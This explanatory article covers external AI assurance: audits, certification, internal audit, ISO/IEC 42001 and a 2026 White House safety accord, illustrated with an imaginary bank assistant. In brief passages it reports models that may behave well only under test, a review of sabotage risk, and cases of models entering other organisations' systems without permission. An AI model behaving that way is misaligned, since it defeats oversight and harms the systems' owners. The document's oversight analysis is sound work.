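# External assurance for AI systems: what auditors, certifiers and regulators check, and how they rely on internal governance

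## What external assurance is and who takes part

In external assurance for artificial intelligence (AI), a party that neither built nor runs an AI system checks the system, or the organisation behind it, for people who cannot check for themselves. The term "assurance" comes from accounting, where it means a conclusion, based on evidence and set criteria, that lets others rely on a claim. For example, shareholders cannot go through a company's books, so an outside accountant does so and signs an opinion. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), applied the same model to AI.

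A market for AI assurance has since developed. Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, estimated in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) that 524 firms in the country sold AI assurance goods or services. The count is loose because 225 of those firms were AI developers and only 84 specialised in assurance. According to the trade association techUK, in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, investors now ask for assurance evidence before they commit money, and insurers consider it when deciding on cover.

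### The parties and the steps

An imaginary bank has an assistant on its website that answers customers' questions about fees, lost cards and loan terms. The bank buys the underlying language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies, from a vendor. Bank staff write the model's standing instructions, connect it to the bank's documents and account records, add filters for forbidden topics and decide when a human clerk takes over. The product is all of these parts together, and the vendor supplies only the model. This arrangement is common because, as techUK points out, most organisations buy their AI rather than build it.

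ICAEW's *three party relationship*, a guide from an English accountancy institute, lists the parties to an assurance engagement as the responsible party, the practitioner and the users. Here the responsible party, or auditee, is the bank, and the practitioner is the external assessor. The users are whoever will rely on the result: customers, the bank's board, an insurer and perhaps a regulator. The bank itself may well hire the assessor.

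The steps are easiest to follow in ISAE 3000, the international standard that accountants use for assurance on anything other than past financial statements. New Zealand's version is XRB's *ISAE (NZ) 3000 (Revised)* (2014). The assessor first settles the subject, which must be something different people could measure in the same way. An assessor could therefore examine whether an assistant quotes the fees in the current price list, but not whether it is "any good".

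The criteria are the benchmarks for the check. XRB requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the users must be able to see them. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a short guide for newcomers, says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

The assessor then gathers evidence and checks that there is enough of it and that it is the right kind. Five hundred near-identical questions about overdrafts, for example, produce a lot of evidence, but almost none of it is relevant to loan terms. Finally, the assessor reaches a conclusion and reports it in writing. If the bank restricts the work so tightly that the assessor doesn't expect to reach a conclusion, the assessor must turn the job down unless the law requires them to accept it.

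CDEI separated the problem of finding out whether a system deserves trust from the problem of communicating that finding to people who are not experts. In DSIT's focus groups, members of the public mostly did not want to study assurance in detail and looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth or a certification mark. The bank's customers may therefore see only a logo and not the careful report behind it.

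### First, second and third parties

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC sort checks by the checker's interest in the outcome (*Conformity assessment*, 2020). A first-party check is one by the organisation that provides the item being checked, or that is itself being checked. A second-party check is one by someone with a user's interest in the item, such as a purchaser. A third-party check is one by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the item.

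The type of check depends on who controls the checker. If the bank hires an outside consultant for an internal audit, the check is still first-party. If the bank sends an audit firm to check the model vendor, the check is second-party because the firm acts for a buyer. ISO/IEC also list regulators who protect consumers as an example of the second party, which surprises people who think of the state as the most independent checker.

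Some writers on AI use the words more loosely. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that includes the bank's own internal audit department, which ISO/IEC's definition excludes.

### Audit, evaluation, certification, accreditation, inspection

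*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, separates ways of collecting evidence from ways of vouching for a result. Mixing the two causes much of the confusion over these terms. Testing, inspection and audit collect evidence, but none of them includes a formal statement that the requirements are met. A laboratory is testing when it puts 2,000 questions to the bank's assistant by a fixed procedure and counts the wrong answers. An inspection is an examination that often rests on professional judgement, as when a specialist reads the assistant's design and decides whether the hand-over to human clerks is adequate. In an audit, the auditor gathers records and other information and compares them with requirements known beforehand.

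Certification is a statement by an outside body that a product, a person or a management system meets a standard. A management system is the set of policies, roles, records and reviews by which an organisation governs its AI. A supplier's own statement about its product is called a declaration. Accreditation is a formal finding by an authoritative body that a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial, and it does not apply to AI systems themselves. A certifier can later suspend or withdraw its statement, and ISO/IEC warn that the statement is not by itself a legal guarantee.

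DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers certifying the people who do AI assurance, certifying the processes they use and accrediting the firms that employ them. All three options apply to the checkers, and the roadmap leaves out the certification of AI products. The two kinds of certification are easy to confuse, but hiring a certified auditor does not mean that a bank's AI assistant is certified.

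AI developers usually use "evaluation" to mean a test of what a model or product does. "Inspection" can also mean a regulator's review of whether a company obeys the law. "Audit" has the least settled meaning of the three. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance* (2023) uses it to cover technical tests of a system's inputs and outputs, compliance checks and regulatory inspections. Kim and colleagues want to keep "audit" for after-the-fact, rather punitive checks of outcomes, and "assurance" for constructive work that also covers how people built the system. Diakopoulos's *Auditing AI Behavior* (2026) nearly reverses this, suggesting "assurance" or "evaluation" for a product team's assessment of its own product. A reader who sees "independent AI audit" in a sales brochure therefore can't tell much about the work unless the seller names the criteria, the evidence and who chose them.

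### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance by how much risk of a wrong conclusion the practitioner accepts. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to reduce that risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and accepts more risk, though XRB still requires the work to raise users' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

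The wording of the conclusion shows how strong the assurance is, though a hurried reader can miss the difference. *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), from Kenya's accountancy institute, ICPAK, describes the same two levels for sustainability reports, with a positive form of conclusion for reasonable assurance and a negative form for limited assurance. Suppose the bank states that its staff review 200 of the assistant's conversations every month and correct each wrong fee they find. For reasonable assurance, a practitioner might pull the records for a sample of months, reread conversations and trace the corrections, then write that in their opinion the statement is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner might interview the manager, read the monthly summaries and follow up anything odd, then write that nothing came to light to suggest the statement is materially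 wrong.

Neither is a guarantee. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recall the long-standing "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes that an audit rules out fraud and auditors understand their job to be more modest. They also point out that a level of assurance measures confidence in the conclusion, whatever the conclusion is. An assessor can be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. (Their paper proposes a separate ladder of four levels for the companies that train the most capable models.)

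### Checking procedures and testing behaviour

An assessor can check whether the bank follows sound procedures or whether the assistant behaves well, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. An assessor can conclude from the bank's records that staff approved every change to the assistant before it went live, as bank policy requires, but staff can approve a bad change. A laboratory can test the assistant and find that it misquoted fees in, say, 12 of 2,000 answers on a given date and in a given configuration. The laboratory can't tell from that result who will notice if the figure is 200 next month.

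Kim and colleagues call evidence about process and evidence about outcomes complementary but incomplete, so they built a method that collects both. It uses interviews to assess the process, and data, models and test results to assess the outcomes. They tried it on a document-tagging tool in a large company and a housing allocation tool in a public agency, and interviewed six experts about the method. They acknowledge that they did not try to show that better process causes better outcomes, which they treat as a widely accepted premise. That is probably fair, but it means that a clean review of procedures can't on its own support a claim that the system behaves well, only a hope that it does.

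People can mistake a test result for one part of a system for a result for the whole. Carnahan and Phelps point out that a safety standard for a coffee pot's cord does nothing about the heating element. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake an abstraction error and describe several ways to make it, most of which the bank could easily fall into. The vendor's model may refuse harmful requests in a plain chat window but still do damage once the bank connects it to account records. A changed filter or a new document source can alter the assistant even if the model stays the same. The tester may also examine the public assistant without knowing about the staff version, which has wider permissions.

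The same paper argues that a check on a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if someone has checked the model too. That seems right for claims about the model's training data or the security of the vendor's systems, but a tester can find out directly whether the assistant quotes the correct overdraft fee.

### Who would check what at the bank

The division below is typical of the roles. Actual contracts and laws draw the lines in different places.

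| Who checks | What they check | What evidence they see | What they leave unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's own staff | Whether the assistant answers correctly, respects bank policy and hands over to a clerk when it should | Instructions, source documents, conversation logs, complaints, the vendor's documentation | The vendor's training data and internal practices; faults in their own assumptions |
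| The bank's internal audit | Whether staff followed the bank's procedures for approval, testing, changes and incidents | Policies, sign-offs, samples of records, interviews | Most individual answers; most of what happens at the vendor |
| The model vendor's assessor | The vendor's model, or the vendor's safety and security practices | Whatever the vendor's contract allows: access to the model, sometimes internal documents and staff | The bank's instructions, documents, filters, account connections and customers |
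| A certifier | Whether the bank's management system meets a standard | Documented policies, records and interviews, on periodic visits | Whether a given answer is right; activities outside the certificate's scope |
| An assurance practitioner | Whether a particular statement by the bank about the assistant or its controls is materially correct | The statement, control records, a sample of checks done again | Everything the statement omits without making it misleading |
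| A testing firm | How the assistant behaves on a set of tasks, including attempts to trick it | A test or live version, its answers, perhaps its instructions and logs | Untested questions, later versions, how the bank handles faults |
| A regulator | Whether the bank obeys the laws in the regulator's charge | Records it can demand, complaints, interviews, sometimes its own tests | Matters outside its remit, and whatever it has not chosen to examine |

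Combining several forms of external assurance can still leave gaps. Suppose the testing firm reports in January, the vendor updates the model in March and the certifier next visits in the autumn. For half a year, only the bank's own staff are in a position to notice that the model's answers have changed.

### Why use outsiders at all

The most obvious reason for external assurance is conflict of interest, since a developer that wants to ship a product is a poor judge of whether it is ready. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date, and they cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a case where a regulated industry relied too heavily on self-certification.

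External assurance is also useful because companies should not publish some of the most telling evidence, such as their security arrangements or the details of how someone might misuse a model. An assessor can read this evidence under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the conclusion. However, assurance firms told DSIT that they struggle to obtain the information they need, partly because clients worry about exposing commercial secrets.

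Outsiders also bring skills that the auditee or its customers lack. A regional bank is unlikely to employ people who spend their days trying to break language models, and it would be wasteful for every bank that buys the same model to repeat the examination. Large developers benefit too. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes have tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. They want private firms to do most of the auditing, because governments struggle to hire and keep specialists, and want public bodies to set the minimum rules and punish negligent auditors. Some of them work for organisations that carry out assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have a stake in the answer. *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, found that the number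 of capable evaluators lags behind the technology, and recorded warnings that whoever pays auditors may capture them.

The main reservation is that an audit's findings have no effect until someone uses them. This is central to Diakopoulos's account, in which regulators, courts, journalists or citizens' groups have to understand the findings and apply them. They can do more with findings that are hard to dispute. For example, the bank has less room to quibble with a study of real conversations donated by customers than with a study of invented ones. Diakopoulos also quotes earlier researchers who say that some of AI's effects on society are not suited to audits at all.

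Older industries rarely rely on independent checks alone. American law requires independent testing of children's products, and Carnahan and Phelps note that this testing operates alongside civil and criminal penalties, import checks and a recall system. If a testing firm tells the bank that its AI assistant misquotes loan terms, the bank may fix the fault, or file the report and do nothing about the fault. Its choice depends a good deal on whether the board, a regulator or a customer's lawyer ever reads the report.

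## Internal controls and how outside assessors rely on them

An outside assessor may spend three weeks on an AI system that its owner runs all year. Most of the evidence about the rest of the year has to come from the owner's internal controls, which are the approvals, tests, limits and reviews that keep the system within the organisation's own rules. Assessors use some of this internal work as it stands and repeat some of it themselves, because repeating all of it would be far too expensive and accepting all of it on trust would mean their opinion only restated the owner's.

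### The three lines

Many large companies divide the internal work according to the three lines model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a global professional association. Most listed companies have adopted it, according to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), and it is especially popular in finance. The IIA still issues guidance on it, most recently in September, as Prickett (2026) reported in *Compliance Week*.

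At the imaginary bank, the first line is the product team that builds and runs the website assistant. The team writes the instructions, tests the answers, fixes faults and has final responsibility for managing the risks. Risk and compliance staff are the second line. They help the product team and challenge it, for example by setting a limit on wrong fee quotes and asking why nobody has tested questions about joint accounts. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the product team and the risk staff do what they claim to do. It doesn't build or approve anything, and it reports to the board of directors, usually through an audit committee.

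Schuett explains that internal audit reports to the board separately because non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and the executives may tell them what they want to hear. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how reliable that assessment is.

The lines are hard to keep separate in AI because the people who know how to test a model are often the people who built it. A bank that moves an engineer from the assistant team into internal audit gains expertise, but the engineer may then audit filters he or she designed. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) recommends a cooling-off period in such cases. The term "internal audit" is also confusing because many writers on AI use it for any check by a company's own staff.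 Testers who report to the head of product are not part of the third line, even if they are excellent.

### The records, and who needs them

Each line produces records. Gomez and colleagues list the evidence an auditor would want at each stage of an AI system's life, with a sample test for each item. The table adapts some of those tests to the bank and adds a few others.

| Record | Who usually keeps it | What an outsider learns from it | A way to test it |
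|---|---|---|---|
| System inventory | Risk staff, from what product teams report | Which AI systems exist, and so what the check should cover | Compare it with vendor invoices and look for systems missing from the list |
| Risk assessment | Product team, with challenge from risk staff | Which harms the bank expected and what limits it set | Compare launch decisions with those limits |
| Test results | Product team or a testing firm | How the assistant behaved on a given date | Rerun a sample; confirm that the tested version is the live one |
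| Change log | Product team | Whether old test results still apply | Look for changes that nobody recorded or approved |
| Incident log | Product team and compliance staff | What went wrong and how staff responded | Follow an incident through to the repair |
| Internal audit's files | Internal audit | What someone has already checked, and how | Repeat some of the checks |
| Board committee minutes | The board's secretary | Whether warnings reached people who could stop a launch | Look for launches that went ahead with safety concerns still open |

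An outside assessor rarely needs all of these. A laboratory that measures how often a system quotes the wrong fee can do without the minutes, but it must know exactly which version it is testing. A certifier needs the minutes and the inventory more than it needs individual answers. An assessor whose opinion covers a whole year needs the change log.

Policies and organisation charts are easy to hand over, but they are weak evidence of what an organisation does in practice. Gomez and colleagues distinguish a control's design from its operation, and argue that an auditor without interviews, incident records and similar material can judge only the design. They cite the credit agency Equifax. Before its 2017 data breach, it had risk registers and written incident procedures, but its staff had left known security holes unpatched.

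Documents alone can support a narrow conclusion. The evaluator METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether outsiders could retrain one of its open models to do dangerous things. METR worked from a description of the method, without using the model, and recommended changes. That is a reasonable basis for judging whether the method was adequate, but not whether OpenAI's staff carried it out well.

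Companies also delete records that assessors later need. One of Gomez and colleagues' sample audit findings describes a company whose routine deletion schedule erased the conversations around an incident before investigators could read them. A bank that deletes customer chats after thirty days would likewise have none from March to show an auditor who asks for them in the autumn.

### When an assessor can use internal audit's work

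Financial auditors have long had rules for this decision. The main international standard is *ISA 610 (Revised 2013)* (2013), from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), and the American counterpart for listed companies is AS 2605. Both concern audits of financial statements, but an assessor of AI systems can ask an internal audit department the same questions.

The IIA's comments on AS 2605 explain that, under this American rule, an external auditor considering internal audit's work should assess the department's competence and objectivity. Objectivity depends largely on the department's position in the organisation. At the bank, the assessor would ask who appoints the head of internal audit, who sets the department's budget, and whether the head of digital products edits its reports before they reach the board. Competence needs closer scrutiny in AI than in most fields. An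 auditor with twenty years' experience of loan files may test each question only once, not realising that the assistant can answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next.

The department must also work by a systematic method with some quality control. AICPA's *Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2014), an American standard, treats similar checks by other employees without that objectivity, competence and discipline as part of the company's controls, which the external auditor has to test like any other control. Suppose the manager of the assistant team rereads 200 conversations a month. The practice is sensible, but the assessor can't treat the manager's findings as an audit.

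The assessor can use more of a good internal audit department's work on some tasks than on others. IIA Netherlands' *New international auditing standard to increase external auditors' scrutiny of internal audit* lists the judgement involved and the risk of a material error among the factors, along with competence and organisational status. Counting whether each change to the assistant has a signature takes almost no judgement, so the assessor might accept internal audit's count after a few spot checks. Deciding whether an answer about early repayment would mislead a customer takes a lot of judgement, and a mistake could have serious consequences, so the assessor should redo most of that work.

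Even where the assessor relies on internal audit, the rule requires them to repeat some of its tests and to discuss their plans with the board or its equivalent. The number of tests they repeat strongly affects their chance of catching internal audit's mistakes. Suppose internal audit checked 60 changes to the assistant and passed them all, but 3 should have failed. An assessor who rechecks 10 at random has about a 43% chance of finding at least one of the mistakes. Rechecking 25 raises the chance to about 81%. If the assessor finds a mistake, they should trust the other results less and recheck more of them.

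An older version of *International Standard on Auditing 610 Using the Work of Internal Auditors* states that external auditors keep sole responsibility for their opinion even when they use internal auditors' work, and that internal audit is not independent of the organisation, however autonomous it is. IFAC notes that some countries restrict or forbid the use of internal auditors' work. The IIA, which represents internal auditors and so has an interest in their standing, has asked the American audit regulator for a clearer and more consistent position on how internal and external auditors relate.

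### How an internal error reaches an outside opinion

In March, a bank's product team asks its AI assistant 2,000 questions and finds 12 wrong answers, which is within the bank's limit. Before launch, an engineer replaces the document that lists the fees and logs the change as "formatting only", but the new document contains last year's overdraft fee. A compliance officer reads the log, sees no reason for a new test and approves the launch. Internal audit later samples this launch, finds a test result, a log entry and an approval, and reports that the control worked. An outside practitioner reads internal audit's file and wrongly concludes that the bank tested the version of the assistant its customers use.

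Three people have now relied on two words in a log without asking the live assistant what an overdraft costs. Asking it twenty questions about fees would probably have exposed the error, as would comparing the tested and live files. Gomez and colleagues suggest this kind of comparison for AI models, using cryptographic fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a file that change if the file changes. The bank's comparison would have to cover instructions, documents and filters. The bank doesn't hold the vendor's model, so for that part it may have only the version name the vendor gives it.

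Repeating a test helps only if the assessor goes back to the original source. Rereading a log entry that describes a change as "formatting only" doesn't show whether the description is accurate. Sampling from the log also can't reveal unlogged changes. To find those, the assessor has to compare the live system with the previous version and look for each difference in the log.

Outside assessments of the largest developers already depend heavily on what those developers tell the assessors. In 2025 METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models might sabotage its work. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed set of assumptions and directly inspected little of the sensitive evidence behind them. METR marked where the evidence was strong and where it was limited, which doesn't remove the dependence on Anthropic's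 answers but lets readers see it.

Financial auditors have been accused of approving accounts despite knowing that a company's records were weak. In 2023 KPMG gave clean opinions on the accounts of three American banks shortly before they collapsed. *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), a report by minority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, alleges that KPMG had known for years about problems at the banks, including poor recordkeeping, and had ignored or justified them. The report was written by one party's staff and argues for tighter regulation of auditors. If the allegations are true, more retesting would not have been enough, because the auditors already knew about the weaknesses.

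### The case for internal audit at frontier developers

Schuett argues that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, should have an internal audit function like a bank's. When he wrote, none of them seemed to have one, but he relied on public information and this may have changed since.

His argument begins with the weaknesses in developers' own safety tests. A developer may fail to test for a dangerous ability, and laboratory results may not carry over to ordinary use. The people who run the tests often built the model and want to release it. Most tests also measure what a model does without explaining why, so a model that behaved well only while under test would pass. Internal auditors could examine how staff choose the tests, attend the meetings where staff discuss the results, and challenge convenient interpretations. They could also check whether the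 company follows its own safety framework, the published policy under which it promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind its models' abilities. A pause would cost so much that the staff involved have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate.

Directors would also benefit. In 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and some directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. Schuett uses the episode to show how much a board's ignorance can matter, but admits that nobody can tell whether internal audit would have changed the outcome. He also suggests that internal audit could receive reports from whistleblowers, though he acknowledges that this is not a typical job for internal auditors. An engineer alarmed by a new model could then reach the board without going through the research lead or leaking secrets.

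The evidence that internal audit helps comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that associate it with better financial performance, stronger controls and less fraud. These are mostly correlations, and well-run companies may be more likely to have good internal auditors. Researchers can study whether internal audit works at companies that train frontier models only after those companies have had it for a while.

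Schuett acknowledges that internal audit has limits. It slows down releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and auditors who found flaws in that work might have added weeks or months. Senior managers find informal ways to influence a formally independent department. The benefits also depend on the individuals involved, and few people know both auditing and frontier AI. He therefore wants outside auditors to complement internal audit and thinks regulation will eventually be necessary.

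Audits can also be too infrequent to keep up with new AI models. Companies usually audit their riskiest areas once a year, but when Gomez and colleagues published their paper on this problem, major models were arriving about every 110 days, so an annual audit would catch roughly one in three. Frequent full audits would exhaust the safety staff who have to answer the auditors' questions. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest shorter reviews of six to eight weeks after an incident or a surprising result, which would provide a lower level of assurance. Automated checks could run continuously on access logs and similar records, but someone would have to audit the checking system as well.

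Gomez and colleagues prefer an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The most sensitive material, such as the files that make up a model, could stay with employees, while the specialists would supply skills and some credibility. The British bank Monzo began in 2018 by outsourcing its whole internal audit function and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. Gomez and colleagues base their comparison of staffing options on their own judgement and examples from other industries, not on trials at AI companies. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers that sign up to the relevant part to decide who gives the board assurance about the largest risks, but it lets them choose the arrangement.

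### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 six companies promised the US government something close to the full arrangement. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new official term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers:

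1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that models don't hack into other systems or reach them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
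4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that someone deals with the problems.

The wording about hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission during testing, and after Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own.

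The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although it allows that governments may eventually turn the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding. It initially had no deadlines, but these followed on 3 December, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the force. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) carries an early report that still describes the accord as "nonbinding".

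*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates from the White House's statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. (Stan lists SpaceX as the sixth company because it owns xAI.) There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

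These dates are in an odd order, because an auditor who starts in early January may have no settled standards to audit against until the end of the month. The company under audit will write those standards, and if the company asks the new auditor to help draft them, the auditor will later have to judge its own work. The internal team's job is also unclear, since under the accord it checks the controls, as internal audit would, but under the December statement it monitors model safety, which is ordinary work for risk staff. A company could meet the deadline by giving both jobs to the same people, but an outside assessor would then have good reason to repeat most of their tests.

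The sharpest published criticism comes from Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, who calls the accord encouraging but objects that it doesn't define who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls and agree a scope that leaves out the largest risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of assessors' work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from such rules. But the omission is real, and it matters more because each developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI already have agreements with embedded assessors, who work inside the company, and it is unclear whether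 those assessors would count under the accord.

Supporters of the accord mostly defend self-regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Trump praising "tremendous self-policing" and David Sacks, who advises him on AI, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that safety is how companies earn trust. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who also signed, described the accord only as "a start".

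These remarks don't answer Desai's objection, since a company can accept responsibility and still hire a friendly auditor. A better defence is that six rivals have accepted the same structure, including a board committee that hears from the auditors, and did so faster than a legislature would have acted. The dates also help, because from 1 January anyone can ask each company to name its auditor, though a company that has hired one can keep naming it for years without producing an audit.

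## Certification of AI management systems

A certifier checks an organisation against a standard that an outside body has published, whereas under the White House accord each developer will write the standards its auditor uses. The main standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, issued in December 2023. An organisation that passes receives a certificate for its AI management system, which it can show to customers, investors and regulators. But the organisation still decides much about the check, including which products the certificate covers and how much risk is acceptable.

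### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The standard, ISO's *Information technology* (2025), is for any organisation that provides or uses AI products, from a sole trader to a public authority. It has the same clause structure as two older standards, ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for the management system. Staff must assess the risks of the organisation's AI, including the possible consequences for individuals and society, and decide how to treat them. The organisation must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results and correct any faults it finds.

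The standard sets no maximum error rate or other pass mark for an AI system. The organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and its managers approve whatever risk remains after treatment. Two banks could therefore both conform even if one tolerated ten times as many wrong answers as the other.

An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls under nine objectives, according to Mohandas's introduction to them for the group Women in CyberSecurity. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Gap Analysis* (2025), by the British certifier ISOQAR, describes each control in plain English. The table applies four of the controls to the imaginary bank's website assistant.

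| Control | What the bank would do | What the bank decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment (A.5.2) | Write down who could lose money through a wrong answer about fees or loans, and how staff will limit the harm | How much harm is tolerable |
| Testing before release (A.6.2.4) | Test the assistant against written release criteria | The questions and the pass mark |
| Event logs (A.6.2.8) | Automatically record when customers use the assistant and when its answers fall outside the expected range | What range to expect and, within the law, how long to keep the logs |
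| Incident notices (A.8.4) | Plan which incidents to report, to whom and how quickly | Which incidents to report beyond those the law requires |

The bank need not adopt all 38 controls. It uses its own risk assessment to decide which controls it needs, then compares them with the annex to make sure it hasn't overlooked a necessary one. It can also add controls of its own. In a document called the statement of applicability, it lists the necessary controls and justifies what it has included and excluded. It can exclude a control if, for example, its risk assessment shows no need for it.

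The bank could reasonably exclude a control on preparing training data, because the vendor trains the model. It would have more trouble excluding a control on incident notices by claiming that the assistant gives only general information, because the assistant can read account records. The certifier can reject a weak justification only if its auditors understand the assistant well enough to recognise one.

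### From application to recertification

The bank first decides what to include in the system it wants certified. It might include the website assistant but leave out the loan-scoring model, which could do customers more harm. According to *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a set of slides from the accreditation body IAS, the certifier then reviews the application, makes sure it has the right expertise and sets the length of the audit based on the bank's size, its outsourcing and the risks of its products.

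The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the bank's documents and check whether it has been carrying out internal audits and management reviews. If they find serious gaps, they can postpone the second stage. In stage 2, they visit the bank, interview staff, watch them work and sample records to see whether people do what the documents describe. For example, they might pick five updates to the assistant and ask for the test results behind each. Before the visit, the bank agrees the dates, learns the auditors' names and can object to any auditor.

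Auditors record a nonconformity when they find that the bank has not met a requirement. Under ISO's *Conformity assessment — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems* (2015), a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it doesn't. A missing review date on one impact assessment would probably be minor, while three launches without the tests that bank policy requires would probably be major. Several minor nonconformities under the same requirement can also amount to a major one.

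The auditors describe the evidence but may not suggest the cause or the remedy, since they would then be judging their own advice on the next visit. The bank has to find the cause and fix the problem. It must close every major nonconformity and have a plan for each minor one before it can receive a certificate. If the certifier can't verify that a major nonconformity has been fixed within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2. People at the certifier who took no part in the audit make the final decision.

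A certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors carry out a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, and the first must take place within twelve months of the certification decision. These audits don't have to cover the whole system, but they always review complaints, changes and earlier nonconformities. A recertification audit in the third year starts the cycle again. The certifier can also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint or a change.

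If the bank stops meeting the requirements or won't allow an audit on time, the certifier suspends the certificate, usually for no more than six months. If the problem remains, the certifier withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope to exclude the failing part. A company can therefore lose certification for one product and still truthfully call itself certified.

### Who checks the certifier

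Anyone can audit a company against ISO/IEC 42001 and issue a certificate, but only a national body such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) can accredit a certifier. UKAS applies ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifiers of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which added rules for AI in July 2025.

The newer rules, ISO's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), prohibit a certifier from consulting for its clients on their AI, security, data protection or risk management systems, or carrying out their internal audits, even under another name. A certifier may give general information, so ISOQAR can offer its plain-English checklist to everyone but couldn't advise the bank, as a client, on how to fill its particular gaps.

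Each auditor needs at least four years' work in information technology or data protection and at least one year related to AI. Team leaders need experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but three information security audits count instead during a transition period of up to two years after 2025. Security audits are limited preparation for judging an AI system, though the substitution is understandable while the standard is new.

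Before the audit, the certifier must also ask whether the client will withhold any records, such as source code or evidence that its controls work. If the certifier concludes that it can't audit the system properly without them, the audit can't take place until the client arranges access. The arrangement relies heavily on the judgement of a firm that the client is paying. In the general rules, ISO lists the client's payment as a potential threat to impartiality.

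Accreditation bodies review certifiers' documents and observe their audits. India's NABCB uses its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS* (2026) to go through ISO/IEC 42006 clause by clause. UKAS formed a technical advisory committee, hired AI specialists and, in 2025, observed certifiers' audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. Each accredited certifier gets a public schedule of what its accreditation covers. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for the British certifier BSI is 34 pages long and includes offices in Dubai, Beijing and Ho Chi Minh City.

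BSI (2025) announced on 17 November 2025 that it was the first certifier to gain UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. It also has Dutch accreditation. LRQA has since announced its own UKAS accreditation, and Manufacturing Chemist reported ISOQAR's in March 2026 (*ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation*). UKAS has finished its pilot programme and now handles applications through its ordinary operations team (UKAS, *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*).

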